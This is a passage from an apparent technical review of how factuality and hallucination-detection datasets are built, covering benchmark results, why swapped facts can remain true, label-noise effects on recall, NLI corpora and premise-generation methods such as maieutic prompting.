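| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 72.1% | 8.5% | 74.2% | 47.0% | 64.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 71.3% | 15.8% | 75.3% | 42.9% | 63.8% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 65.3% | 55.6% | 84.4% | 42.6% | 57.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 63.5% | 15.6% | 66.0% | 25.3% | 40.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 53.8% | 0.3% | 53.8% | 25.4% | 15.0% |

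GPT-5 Mini has lower accuracy than GPT-5.4 but was right more often when it gave a firm verdict, so their ranking depends on how "uncertain" answers are scored. GPT-5 Mini is not necessarily the better detector, because it may have given firm verdicts only on the easier texts.

The score for locating errors is F1, which falls when a model misses an error or flags correct text. All seven models did worse at locating errors than at deciding whether a text contained any. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best at every task in the table, though all these models date from the first half of 2026 or earlier.

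The half credit for "uncertain" answers has a larger effect on the 500 English descriptions of invented things. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 53.4% on these and GPT-5 Mini scored 96.7%, although the published rates imply that neither model ever accepted an invented thing as real. Gemini answered "uncertain" 93.2% of the time, while GPT-5 Mini usually called the description false. "Uncertain" is arguably the better answer, because someone who has never heard of a village cannot be sure that it doesn't exist.

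#### Results by tier and type of change

Recall is the share of false texts that a model flags, here with half credit for "uncertain". Average recall across the 14 models was 87.5% for obvious errors, 76.7% for moderate ones and 81.6% for subtle ones. The models also scored lowest at locating moderate errors, averaging 39.5%.

Subtle errors may have been easier to detect than moderate ones because subtle texts contain more errors. The full example for the subtle tier has six changes, compared with four for the moderate tier and three for the obvious one, and a model has to detect only one to flag the text. Subtle texts can also contain invented details, which a model may be able to detect even if it hasn't learned the facts. Models corrected 81.7% of the subtle errors they located, the highest rate of any tier, perhaps because a model can correct an invented detail by deleting it. A cleaner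 test of the effect of size would make one change per text and vary only how far the new value is from the original.

Recall also doesn't measure false alarms. In *Time Present and Time Past* (2026), a test on documents that change over time, nine models working from memory flagged an average of 78.9% of altered clauses but left only 30.8% of accurate clauses unflagged. Giving them retrieved evidence raised these figures to 93.9% and 69.3%.

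HaluCheck seems to have a milder version of this problem. Average recall across the tiers is about 82%, but average accuracy is about 65%. If half the test texts are correct, the models classified only about 48% of those correctly. High recall for obvious errors may therefore partly reflect models flagging texts regardless of whether they contain errors. Each tier needs a matching set of unaltered texts to rule this out.

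Qiu and colleagues break down results by type of error only for agent records, so there are no separate scores for names, dates and numbers. Models flagged 83.9% of records in which the agent misread a tool's output, 82.4% of those with a faulty tool call and 73.3% of those with a faulty plan. Subtler errors were harder to locate in these records. When models flagged a record, they identified the step where the error began 56.0% of the time for obvious errors, 47.2% for moderate ones and 45.4% for subtle ones. The builders altered only one step in each record, which fits the idea that multiple changes obscured this pattern in the text data.

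#### Fine-tuning and natural errors

Qiu and colleagues also tested whether training on HaluCheck's errors could produce a better detector. They fine-tuned two small models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, on 2,500 false and 2,500 correct examples from each of three parts of the dataset: Chinese text, English text and English agent records. The models got better at detecting, locating and correcting errors in HaluCheck's test set, which shared no items with the training data.

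Among other datasets, the fine-tuned models improved substantially on C-Faith, a set of Chinese questions and answers, but got worse on English text from HaluEval and on agent records from AgentHallu. Qiu and colleagues suspect that the types of error and the complexity of the context differ too much from those in the training data. A language model wrote the false answers in the HaluEval test too, so training on one generator's errors evidently does not always help with another's.

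They then compared the 14 original models' scores on HaluCheck with their scores on natural errors in 400 texts and 693 agent records from other datasets. A correlation of 1 would mean the two sets of scores rise together in a perfectly straight line.

| Part of HaluCheck | Correlation for accuracy | Correlation for recall |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chinese text | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| English text | 0.95 | 0.70 |
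| English agent records | 0.17 | 0.87 |

For text, a model that does well on HaluCheck is very likely to do well on natural errors. This supports using the benchmark to compare models, though the 14 models range from Llama-3.1-8B to Gemini 3.1 Pro, and almost any knowledge test would rank those two in the same order. The correlation does not show that a model would catch the same percentage of natural errors as of HaluCheck errors. For agent records, the correlation in accuracy is too weak to distinguish from zero, so HaluCheck is a poor guide to which model judges real agent records most accurately.

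### MedFabric: changing a single word

In *MedFabric*, Kwok, Qian and colleagues (2026) kept the change as small as they could. Their 646 pairs of medical answers usually differ by a word or number, although a minority of the false answers add a whole clause. An earlier dataset, MedHallu, paired true answers written by people with false ones written by a language model. A simple classifier using only word choice told those apart with 88% accuracy. Kwok and colleagues therefore had GPT-4o rewrite the true answers before altering them. Classifiers based on style or vocabulary then scored between 31% and 56%, where 50% is chance.

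An altered answer was kept only if a language model wrongly preferred it to the true one. This filter makes the test hard by design, but it also favours alterations that are not errors. Three annotators with biomedical training reviewed 120 pairs, and the disputed pairs were then checked against the full source documents. After this check, 85.8% of the altered answers were found to contain a factual error. Most of the others added something that the evidence neither stated nor contradicted.

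The next table shows how often a detector with access to evidence caught each type of change.

| Type of change | Example | Share of dataset | Caught |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Negation | "with" → "without" head injuries | 10.7% | 58.8% |
| Entity or term | TNF-α → IL-6 | 54.2% | 66.2% |
| Number or dose | below 60 → below 50 | 30.5% | 76.5% |
| Direction | a higher → a lower incidence | 2.6% | 82.4% |

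Kwok and colleagues explain this order of difficulty by what a detector can check. It can look for a number in the evidence, but a negation keeps all the medical terms and reverses what the sentence says about them. The explanation is reasonable, but part of the order is tentative because the dataset has only about 17 changes of direction, too few to show that they are easier to detect than changed numbers. The gap between numbers and entities is based on many more examples. The results also come from a single detector that could consult a passage, and exact numbers might be harder for a model working from memory.

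The number of changed words made no clear difference to detection. The detector caught 73% of changes to a single token (a word or part of a word), 66% of changes to two or three tokens, 70% of changes to between four and ten, and 60% of longer ones. This is consistent with ClashEval, where larger changes were easier to resist because the new value was further from a believable answer. Those changes didn't necessarily involve more words, since "Rob Greene" and "Blob Lawnface" each replace two.

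Evidence mattered far more than the length of the edit. Kwok and colleagues gave two models the right passage, the top search result, no passage, or a mismatched passage. The scores are macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for true and false answers. A model that always gives the same verdict scores 33.3.

| Passage supplied | GPT-4o | Qwen3-4B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right passage | 91.3 | 71.1 |
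| Top search result | 89.5 | 68.2 |
| None | 60.2 | 57.4 |
| Wrong passage | 47.2 | 35.0 |

The task is close to natural language inference when the model has the right passage, but without it the model has to recall the medical fact. Both models did worse with a wrong passage than with none, which Kwok and colleagues attribute to misplaced reliance on the passage. Qwen3-4B's score is also close to 33.3, so it may have been giving nearly every answer the same verdict. An irrelevant passage supports neither the true answer nor the false one, so a model that treats missing support as proof of error will reject both.

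The three annotators scored only 53.3 by majority vote when they used a retrieved extract to identify errors. Kwok and colleagues attribute this to extracts that did not contain the fact needed to identify the error. GPT-4o scored much higher with search results, but that score calls for some caution because GPT-4o also generated the altered answers and was given five worked examples before judging them.

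Kwok and colleagues limited the damage from wrong passages with little computation by withholding a verdict when the passage shared few words with the question. With right and wrong passages mixed equally, this raised the score from 61.0 to 74.2, but the detector then gave a verdict on only about half the questions. The equal mix was a deliberate stress test, since the search found the right passage for at least 93% of the questions in this dataset.

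## When an altered statement is not actually false

Plausible replacements make harder test items, but they are also more likely to produce true statements. *HaSa* (2023) measured this on knowledge graphs, databases that store each fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as (Mozart, born in, Salzburg). It generated "false" facts by replacing the object, then checked them against a list of true facts missing from the graph. Replacements chosen to be hard produced far more true statements than random ones did. Anyone building difficult items therefore needs to know when a swap is certain to produce a falsehood.

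### The condition for a guaranteed contradiction

*It's a Contradiction—No, it's Not* (Ritter, Downey and colleagues, 2008) sets out what a program must know to conclude that "Mozart was born in Salzburg" contradicts "Mozart was born in Vienna". Both sentences must refer to the same Mozart, a person must have only one birthplace, and Salzburg and Vienna must be incompatible answers. "Mozart was born in Austria" does not contradict "Mozart was born in Salzburg", even though the first two conditions hold, because Salzburg is in Austria.

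A relation R is single-valued, or functional, if R(x, y₁) and R(x, y₂) together imply that y₁ = y₂. "Born in" is single-valued, although different subjects can share a value, as everyone born in Salzburg does. Replacing y with y′ in a true claim R(x, y) guarantees a false one if R is single-valued for x and y′ is neither another name for y nor otherwise compatible with it.

Ritter and colleagues searched 117 million web pages for pairs of statements that gave the same subject two different values, using the 20 relations that their program judged most likely to allow only one value per subject. They checked 8,844 pairs by hand and found 110 genuine contradictions, or 1.2%. Five of the 20 relations actually allowed more than one value, and many other pairs used synonyms, gave a city in one statement and its country in the other, or concerned two people with the same name.

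Random swaps should produce false statements much more than 1.2% of the time, because a city drawn at random is rarely the subject's birthplace. Two values found on the web for one subject are usually compatible, since people mostly write true things. The 1.2% figure from the web is more relevant to dataset builders who take replacements from the same article. An article about Mozart will mention both Salzburg and Austria, and either can correctly be given as his birthplace.

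Ambiguous names caused 49% of the false alarms in Ritter and colleagues' contradiction detector. "John Smith was born in 1883" is true of some John Smith, so a claim needs enough detail to identify its subject.

### Several correct answers

"Terry Pratchett wrote *Good Omens*" stays true if Neil Gaiman's name replaces Pratchett's, because they wrote it together. "Albert Einstein was a citizen of Switzerland" stays true if "the United States" replaces "Switzerland". These swaps would matter less in FactCC's training data, where an altered sentence only has to lack support in its article, but in factuality data they cause true statements to be labeled false.

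One remedy is to use only single-valued relations, those that allow one correct value per subject. In *When Does Consistency Pay Off?*, a study of programs that extract facts from documents, Sun (2026) accepted 10 of the 23 relations considered, rejecting "citizen of" because a person can hold dual citizenship. A relation can also look single-valued because facts are missing from the data. When annotators added missing facts to 998 documents, conflicts with Wikidata's single-value declarations rose from 17 to 61.

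For *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, Wu and Wei (2026) built more than 1.1 million true and false statements, making each false one by swapping in an object from another subject. They labelled the statements by database lookup. They acknowledge that a swap is certain to produce a false statement only if the subject has only one object for that relation, and they kept 37 relations that they describe as near one-to-one. However, these include "is a citizen of", "speaks the language" and "was written by". In their main example, "Bruce Darnell served in United States Army" becomes "Bruce Darnell served in United States Marine Corps". The second statement is probably false, but the first does not rule it out, because a person can serve in both.

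A relation that normally has one value can have exceptions. *FLORA* (2025), a method for matching knowledge graphs, therefore scores how close each relation is to single-valued, from 0 to 1, both overall and for each subject. "Has capital" scores highly overall but not for South Africa, which has three capitals (Pretoria, Bloemfontein and Cape Town).

*Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (2026) keeps only pairs of subject and relation that have a unique or "clearly primary" answer, which excludes relations such as "has child". A clearly primary answer is enough to decide what a model should say, but not to label a statement with a swapped answer as false, because secondary answers may also be true.

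Rewording a statement can sometimes ensure that altering it makes it false. Many people have climbed Everest, so "Hillary and Tenzing climbed Everest" could still be true with other names. Replacing both names in "Hillary and Tenzing were the first people to climb Everest" makes the claim false, because words such as "first" and "only" limit a relation to a single answer.

### Compatible names, numbers and dates

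Even when a model generates the replacement, it can produce an alias of the original. *Less is More for Improving Automatic Evaluation of Factual Consistency* (Wang, Kulkarni and Qi, 2024) examined the training data for AlignScore, a model that checks text against a source. AlignScore's developers had hidden the correct answers to questions and asked another model to fill the gaps with wrong ones. Many of the supposedly wrong answers were similar or identical to the correct ones.

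AlignScore also handled number formats badly. When a source put the Blue Ridge Mountains at about 2,000 ft, it scored a claim of "2,000 ft" at 0.98 and "2000 ft" at 0.02. Wang and colleagues added training examples that rewrite "100" as "one hundred", labeled consistent, and others that change "100" to "101", labeled inconsistent. Changing "100" to "101" contradicts an exact count, but not "about 100 people" or "at least 100 people", which 101 people would satisfy.

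A slightly altered number can also be true because of rounding. Changing Everest's height from 8,848 to 8,849 metres doesn't make the claim false, because a survey announced in 2020 put the height at 8,848.86 metres, which rounds to 8,849. Changing it to "29,032 feet" also leaves the claim true because only the unit changes.

Dates are easiest to compare as intervals. *Time and Space* (2026), which describes a memory system for personal AI agents, represents each event as an interval whose length is the finest unit of time its source supports. "29 May 1953" covers a day and "1953" covers a year. These intervals overlap, so replacing one date with the other does not create a contradiction. Replacing a year with a specific day is also unsafe. If the original says only that Hillary and Tenzing reached the summit of Everest in 1953, changing the date to "2 June 1953" makes the statement false,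 but nobody could infer that from the original.

Some claims that seem to conflict are compatible because they leave out a condition. "Water boils at 100 °C" and "Water boils at 90 °C" are each true at a different air pressure, and the second holds about 3,000 metres above sea level. Adding "at sea level" to both sentences makes them contradict each other.

### Facts that change over time

"Ram Nath Kovind is the president of India" was true in 2021, and replacing his name with Droupadi Murmu's made it false. She succeeded him on 25 July 2022, so both labels are now wrong. Because the sentences are in the present tense, their truth depends on when someone reads them.

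Recent work on time-dependent questions avoids this by storing dates with each fact. *STAIR* (2026) records each fact as a subject, relation, object, start date and end date. Kovind's presidency would be (India, president, Ram Nath Kovind, 25 July 2017, 25 July 2022). *Time and Space* includes the start of an interval but excludes its end, so only Murmu counts as president on the day of the handover. If a fact has no recorded end, the system treats it as true only as far as its data shows.

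*Time and Space* also separates the time of an event from the period over which a fact holds. Swapping a date has different effects in the two cases.

| True claim | New date | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hillary and Tenzing first climbed Everest in 1953 | 1978 | False, because a first ascent happens once |
| Mount Etna erupted in 2017 | 2021 | True, because it erupted in both years |
| Grover Cleveland was US president in 1886 | 1888 | True, because it falls in the same term |
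| Grover Cleveland was US president in 1886 | 1890 | False, because he was out of office |
| Grover Cleveland was US president in 1886 | 1894 | True, because he was president again |

Changing the date of an event makes the claim false if the event happened only once. If the claim is about something that was true over one or more periods, changing the date makes it false only if the new date falls outside all of them. Dataset builders therefore need to know when each period started and ended, but the original sentence usually gives only one date.

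Even when a statement specifies the year, changing the name can leave it true. For example, both Barack Obama and Donald Trump were US president in 2017. *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (2026) deals with this by keeping only the years with a single correct answer in its data, which run from 2010 to 2020. It also accepts recognised aliases.

Adding a date to a claim makes its true-or-false label more reliable and the test fairer. In *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026), four models sometimes preferred an outdated answer to a plain question but switched to the current one when the prompt included a time cue. A model that misjudges an undated claim may have learned the fact but be judging the claim for the wrong year.

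### Reversed arguments

A builder can also alter a true claim by swapping its subject and object. The sentence that results is false if the relation is asymmetric, meaning that R(x, y) rules out R(y, x), but still true if the relation is symmetric, meaning that each direction implies the other. Many relations are neither, so the swapped sentence may be true or false.

| Type of relation | True claim | Reversed claim | What follows |
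| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Asymmetric | Leeds is north of London | London is north of Leeds | The reversal is false |
| Symmetric | Marie Curie was married to Pierre Curie | Pierre Curie was married to Marie Curie | The reversal is true |
| Neither | Arsenal have beaten Chelsea | Chelsea have beaten Arsenal | Nothing |

Suo and Emami (2026) use reversals to test translations from English into formal logic. They labelled 427 relation names as symmetric, asymmetric or unknown. For an asymmetric relation, they give a theorem prover (a program that checks logical deductions) the rule that R(x, y) implies not-R(y, x). They count a reversal as incompatible with the original only if the prover then derives a contradiction.

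The check works well for statements about named individuals, because the rule does not allow both the original, R(a, b), and its reversal, R(b, a), to be true. A classifier based on these checks identified 88% of such reversals, but only 8–13% of reversals of statements about "every" member of a group.

Suo and Emami trace the difference to logic rather than to a fault in the prover. A statement about every member of a group is trivially true if the group is empty, so "Every unicorn is taller than Napoleon" and "Napoleon is taller than every unicorn" do not contradict each other. A less artificial example is that for every town in Belgium, there is some town further south and some town further north. Both statements are true even though the relation is asymmetric.

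When the prover finds that two statements are logically independent, Suo and Emami discard the reversal. Only about 13% of reversals inside "every" statements survive. They accept this loss to avoid keeping items whose labels may be wrong.

### Broken text and wrong labels

A swap can also produce a nonsensical sentence. Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, altered passages to test whether small models would decline to answer from misleading evidence. A program shifted years by 10, 20 or 30, changed other numbers by 10–30%, and replaced names with others of the same type. Setiawan rated a random sample of 200 swaps.

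| Rating | Swaps | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fluent | 118 (59%) | Jaime Jarrín, instead of Ram Nath Kovind, takes office as president of India in 2017 |
| Borderline | 56 (28%) | A programme airs on "the Pakistan Navy (NBC)" |
| Broken | 26 (13%) | Indonesia's opponent changes from the Dutch Empire to Samuel Adams Brewery |

The broken swaps had replacements of the wrong kind or impossible dates, such as a conviction dated before the alleged crime. Organisation swaps were broken most often (41%), because the same tag covers companies, sports teams and political parties. For people and locations, 9–10% were broken. With a sample of 200, the overall rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 17%, and that range does not include the uncertainty from relying on one rater's judgement.

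These ratings describe how the text reads, so the 13% is not a rate of wrong labels. The absurd brewery sentence is certainly false, while the *Good Omens* swap reads perfectly but is true. *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text* counts the two faults separately, reporting 30 altered items that contained no factual error and 75 that were recognizable as altered because of bad grammar or the replacement itself.

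Broken text makes errors easier to notice, though the effect here was small. Across all models and prompts, models answered from misleading passages 33.0% of the time on the full set and 34.1% of the time on the fluent and borderline swaps in the sample. Wrong labels are a worse problem because they penalise a model for correct answers.

### What wrong labels do to a score

Suppose a share e of the items labelled false are actually true. A model flags a share r of the genuinely false items and a share f of the true ones. Its measured recall across all the items labelled false is then:

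measured recall = (1 − e)r + ef

The first term comes from the items that are actually false and the second from the mislabelled ones. If e = 0.1, r = 0.95 and f = 0.05, measured recall is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.86. The model catches 95% of real errors but appears to catch only 86%. The next table keeps the same model and varies the share of wrong labels.

| Share of "false" items that are true | Measured recall | Apparent misses that were correct answers |
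| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 0.95 | 0% |
| 2% | 0.93 | 28% |
| 5% | 0.91 | 50% |
| 10% | 0.86 | 68% |
| 20% | 0.77 | 83% |

The last column matters most for strong models. At 10% noise, even a perfect model would score only 0.90, and two-thirds of this model's apparent misses are true statements that it correctly did not flag.

Noise also makes a model with more false alarms look better. A second model with the same r but an f of 0.30 would have a measured recall of 0.885, higher than the first model's, even though it catches the same share of errors and wrongly flags six times as many true statements.

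The formula assumes that a model flags mislabelled items as often as other true statements. It may flag them more often, because it is easier to miss that Gaiman co-wrote a book when the sentence names only him. Those mistakes would count as correct answers and raise the measured score.

A builder who knows e and f can recover the real rate by rearranging the formula: r = (measured recall − ef) / (1 − e). Estimating e requires checking a sample by hand, and a small sample gives an imprecise estimate. If 10 of 100 sampled items are true, e could plausibly be from about 5% to 18%. With a measured recall of 0.86, r could then be from about 0.90 to 1.

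Other measures have similar limits. Wu and Wei train probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity, to separate true statements from false ones. Their error measure is the probability that a probe ranks a random true statement as more likely to be false than a random false one, with ties counting as half. Even a perfect probe could do no better than chance on statements that are labelled false but are actually true, so its error would be half the fraction of false-labelled statements that are true. If that fraction were 4%, the error would be 0.02. The lowest error they report for the Qwen2.5 models is 0.056.

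### Filters and their costs

Looking up each altered fact in a database removes some statements that happen to be true, but databases are incomplete. *CoDEx* (2020), a benchmark for filling gaps in knowledge graphs, points out that a missing fact is unseen rather than false. Its builders found random replacements trivially easy to reject, so they generated plausible ones and labelled them by hand. Most disagreements with a second annotator were over statements that the builders had marked true and the annotator marked false. Hand-labelling therefore leaves some doubtful cases, though the builders' caution about marking statements false should have kept most of these out of the false set.

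Wang and colleagues removed invented answers that were too similar to the correct ones, using rules and a similarity threshold of 0.85. This catches aliases, but it could also remove answers that are close to the correct one but still false. A lower threshold would catch more aliases but also remove more of these hard items.

Limiting the data to simple sentences makes it easier to alter statements and extract facts reliably, but makes the data less like ordinary writing. *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (2026) tested a memory system that replaces outdated facts with newer ones. The system worked about 97% of the time on templates with one changeable value. On a benchmark of more natural contradictions, it extracted the facts only about 44% of the time, partly because sentences contained several values and some alterations were malformed. The researchers set that benchmark aside as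 flawed.

Setiawan's pipeline rejected replacements that contained digits, were much longer than the original answer or shared a name with it. It also skipped passages where other words might reveal the original answer. These rules left only 202 of 500 questions from Google searches and 330 of 500 from HotpotQA, whose questions often require two facts. The remaining questions were also easier. Given the correct passages, models were more accurate on them than on the rejected questions, by 22.6 points for the search questions and 10.7 points for HotpotQA. Setiawan attributes this to swaps working best when the answer is a short, clean fact.

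## Generating premises that support or contradict a claim

"Eating a balanced diet improves overall health" contains no name, date or number to change, so a dataset builder who wants related false statements has to write new sentences or have a language model write them. These sentences can be premises for the claim, premises for its denial, or consequences of the claim, though papers often call all of them premises. The builder needs to know which kind each sentence is before labeling it true or false.

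### What each kind of statement shows

For the claim "Mount Everest is 8,848 metres tall", a supporting premise is "Everest is 8,848 metres tall and Lhotse is 8,516 metres tall", because it entails the claim. A contradictory premise is "Everest is less than 8,700 metres tall", because it entails that the claim is false. "Everest is more than 8,000 metres tall" is a consequence of the claim, because the claim entails it.

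A dataset builder usually knows whether the claim is true and wants to label the generated statement. A fact-checking system instead evaluates the generated statements first, then uses them to decide whether the claim is true.

| Generated statement | If the statement is true | If the statement is false |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Supporting premise | The claim is true | Nothing follows |
| Contradictory premise | The claim is false | Nothing follows |
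| Consequence | Nothing follows | The claim is false |

When the claim is known to be true, its contradictory premises are false and its consequences are true, but its supporting premises may be true or false. It is therefore better to ask for consequences to get more true statements. Supporting premises are useful when the claim is false, because they must then be false too.

Labels are less certain when a claim depends on several premises. For example, "All birds can fly" and "Penguins are birds" together entail "Penguins can fly". Because the conclusion is false, at least one premise must be false, but logic alone doesn't identify which one, so it would be a mistake to label both false.

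### Sentences written by people: SNLI and MNLI

*A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) describes SNLI, a collection of 570,152 sentence pairs built with the help of about 2,500 online workers. Each worker saw the caption of a photo, but not the photo, and wrote three new captions: one that was definitely true of the photo, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. For the caption "Two dogs are running through a field", the instructions gave "There are animals outdoors" as definitely true, "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" as possibly true, and "The pets are sitting on a couch" as definitely false.

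NLI researchers call the first sentence of a pair the premise and the second the hypothesis. The SNLI workers received the premise and wrote the hypothesis, so they produced consequences and contradictions, not premises. A dataset builder can still get a premise from the same pair by treating the second sentence as the claim. For example, the caption about the dogs is a premise for "There are animals outdoors".

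Four other people then labelled each of about 57,000 pairs. The majority label, counting the writer's own vote, matched the writer's intended label in 91.2% of cases. In the other 8.8%, the majority chose a different label or no label got three of the five votes. This 8.8% is a rough estimate of how often the intended label is wrong when people write sentences to fit it, and it may be slightly too low because the writer's vote counts. Agreement was highest for contradictions (Fleiss' kappa 0.77), followed by entailments (0.72) and neutral pairs (0.60).

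Bowman and colleagues also had to decide when two sentences describe the same thing. A report of a boat sinking in the Pacific contradicts a report of one sinking in the Atlantic only if both describe the same event. Without that assumption, almost no sentences except sweeping generalisations would contradict others. But if every pair is assumed to describe one event, a sentence about Ruth Bader Ginsburg joining the US Supreme Court contradicts "I had a sandwich for lunch today".

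Writing both captions about one photo avoids most such absurdities, but it gives "contradiction" a narrower meaning than it has for claims about the world. For example, SNLI labels "A black race car starts up in front of a crowd of people" and "A man is driving down a lonely road" as a contradiction. The two captions can't describe the same photo, but both are surely true somewhere, so labelling the second false because the first is true would be meaningless.

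NLI models can treat a premise and a claim as referring to the same thing when they don't. *On Reference (In-)Determinacy in Natural Language Inference* (2025) paired claims from FEVER with sentences from the wrong Wikipedia pages. Most of these pairs should be neutral, but the model predicted contradiction much more often than entailment.

MNLI, which Kryściński and colleagues compared with their swapped sentences, extends SNLI's procedure to ten kinds of text, including fiction, travel guides and telephone calls. *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) describes the collection of about 433,000 pairs and defines an entailed sentence as one that is "necessarily true or appropriate" whenever the premise is true. The instructions for most non-fiction asked more simply for a sentence that was "definitely correct about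 the situation or event". In the pairs that other people checked, the majority label matched the writer's 92.6% of the time, but all five labels agreed only 58.2% of the time.

One published example pairs "I am a lacto-vegetarian" with "I enjoy eating cheese too much to abstain from dairy". Three of the four people who checked it chose neutral and one chose entailment. The first sentence makes the second more believable, since lacto-vegetarians eat dairy, but it doesn't explain why this person eats it.

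*Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) gave SNLI's instructions to language models instead of people and looked for surface clues in the sentences the models wrote. Using models is much cheaper than hiring 2,500 workers, but it still produces consequences and contradictions of a given sentence, so generating premises requires a different task.

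### Working back from a claim: EntailmentBank

Dalvi, Jansen and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Answers with Entailment Trees*, started from claims and had people find premises for them. Their dataset, EntailmentBank, contains 1,840 trees of premises, each leading to a school-level science claim. Three trained annotators built the trees, starting each one from a question and its correct answer. A program suggested relevant facts, and the annotator combined a few into an intermediate conclusion, then combined that with further facts until the claim followed. A second annotator reviewed every step. Each tree took about 20 minutes to build, and the average tree contains 7.6 statements and 3.2 steps.

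One claim in the dataset is that the northern hemisphere will have the most sunlight in summer. Its premises, slightly reworded, are:

1. The northern hemisphere is a hemisphere of the Earth.
2. A hemisphere of the Earth is a place.
3. If a place is in summer, it will have the most sunlight.

No single premise is enough. The first two seem too obvious to write down, but Dalvi and colleagues wanted trees to include everything a young child would need to know. That rule leaves less room for unstated assumptions.

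The steps are not always strict entailments, though. The guidelines allow conclusions that "a person would typically infer". In one step, the premises "an animal's shell is usually hard" and "something hard can be used for protection" lead to the conclusion that shells are usually hard for protection. The premises show that a hard shell can be used for protection, but not that this is why shells are hard.

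Dalvi and colleagues then trained versions of T5 to build the trees. When the model received exactly the facts it needed, 35% of its trees matched the annotators' trees completely. This understates its performance, because a valid tree can have a different structure. People judged 50 trees and accepted 58% of them.

The researchers also examined 100 steps from trees that did not match. Of the faulty steps, 47% had a conclusion that did not follow from the premises, and 41% just repeated a premise.

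In the test closest to generating premises from scratch, the model received only a question and its answer and had to write the whole tree. About 35% of the sampled trees were valid and informative. Around a quarter of the rest were valid but mostly repeated the question and answer. The models date from 2021, and newer ones would probably do better. But this is one of the few direct measurements of how often generated premises lead to their claim.

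### Arguing for both answers: maieutic prompting

People often want to know whether a claim is true, not just find premises for one they already accept. In *Maieutic Prompting*, Jung, Welleck and colleagues (2022) asked GPT-3 to explain why a statement was true and why it was false, then looked for the most consistent overall interpretation. "Maieutic" refers to Socrates' method of questioning people to expose contradictions in their beliefs.

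The method has four stages:

1. **Explain both answers.** The prompt gives the claim followed by "True, because", and GPT-3 completes the sentence. It then does the same after "False, because".
2. **Test each explanation.** GPT-3 judges the explanation and its negation separately. The explanation passes if GPT-3 calls one true and the other false. This test is needed because GPT-3 sometimes accepted opposites, such as that one comes before zero and that one comes after zero.
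3. **Repeat.** If an explanation fails, GPT-3 explains why that explanation might be true and why it might be false. In the main experiments this happened at most once per branch, and the program removed branches that did not end in an explanation that passed.
4. **Choose the answer.** A solver assigns true or false to every statement so as to satisfy the most important constraints.

There are two kinds of constraint. A belief constraint represents whether the model judges a statement at the end of a branch to be true. If the model gives probability p to "true" for the statement and q to "true" for its negation, the weight is (p − q) / (p + q). With p = 0.95 and q = 0.05, the weight is 0.9. A consistency constraint treats an explanation as implying the answer it was written for. Its weight is the probability of the model writing the explanation after that answer, divided by the sum of the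 probabilities of writing it after that answer and after the opposite one. An explanation written for "False" that is three times as likely after "False, because" as after "True, because" gets a weight of 3 / (3 + 1) = 0.75.

As an example, take the false claim "Water boils at 100 °C at the summit of Everest". Suppose the model produces these explanations:

- **A**, for true: "Water boils at the same temperature everywhere."
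- **B**, for false: "Water boils at about 70 °C at the summit of Everest."

B passes the test and A fails, so the model writes two more explanations about A:

- **C**, for A being true: "Pure water has a fixed boiling point."
- **D**, for A being false: "Water boils at a lower temperature at high altitude."

The weights in the next table are invented for illustration. The last two columns show the best assignment if the claim is false and if it is true. An implication counts as satisfied whenever its first part is false, as in ordinary logic.

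| Constraint | Weight | Claim false | Claim true |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| B is true | 0.6 | Satisfied | Broken |
| C is true | 0.4 | Broken | Broken |
| D is true | 0.9 | Satisfied | Satisfied |
| If A, the claim is true | 0.9 | Satisfied | Satisfied |
| If B, the claim is false | 0.7 | Satisfied | Satisfied |
| If C, A is true | 0.7 | Satisfied | Satisfied |
| If D, A is false | 0.8 | Satisfied | Satisfied |
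| **Total satisfied weight** | **5.0 possible** | **4.6** | **4.0** |

No assignment satisfies everything, because C and D point to opposite conclusions about A. The solver drops C, which has the lowest weight, and keeps D. Making the claim true would also require dropping B, so the solver labels the claim false. This kind of problem is called weighted MAX-SAT (maximum satisfiability), and standard software can solve it.

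The solver assumes the implications are valid, but some are not. For example, A does not strictly entail the claim, because water could boil at the same temperature everywhere without that temperature being 100 °C. A consistency weight reflects which answer made the explanation more likely, not whether the answer follows from the explanation.

Jung and colleagues got better results when an NLI model decided which statements entailed or contradicted each other. On Com2Sense, a set of true-or-false commonsense questions, this version was 72.5% accurate, compared with 65.6% for the version with likelihood weights and 58.1% for asking GPT-3 directly. Accuracy was also lower, at 61.3%, when GPT-3 explained the claim but not its own explanations.

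Maieutic prompting was designed to answer questions, so the labels it gives to explanations are by-products. Six experts rated the explanations that the solver had marked true for 50 questions the method got right and 50 it got wrong. For the questions it got wrong, the experts judged the explanations entirely factual in only 42% of their ratings. Anyone building a dataset would therefore need to check such explanations before adding them as true statements.

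### Generating premises with newer models: InteGround

In *INTEGROUND*, Cheng, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-70B write premises that could prove a claim. They used the premises as search queries because a document supporting the claim may share more words with a premise than with the claim itself.

The prompt includes two examples based on EntailmentBank. In one, the claim is that the Earth's rotation makes stars move relative to the horizon at night. One of the five premises is that the Earth's rotation makes stars appear to move across the sky at night, which is almost the same statement. A model that imitates this example could easily restate a claim instead of giving reasons for it.

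The results depended on the type of claim. Cheng and colleagues measured what share of the necessary evidence appeared in the top five search results, using four search methods. Compared with searching for the claim alone, adding generated premises raised this share by 6 to 9 percentage points on MuSiQue, whose questions require several linked facts. It lowered the share by 2 to 9 points on WiCE, a set of claims from Wikipedia, although Cheng and colleagues describe premise generation as the best of the four query-writing methods they tried.

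These figures don't show how many of the premises were true or entailed the claim, since a premise can contain the right search terms even if it is false, or lead to the wrong page even if it is true. Cheng and colleagues tested whether models notice a missing premise, which is relevant to checking generated premises.

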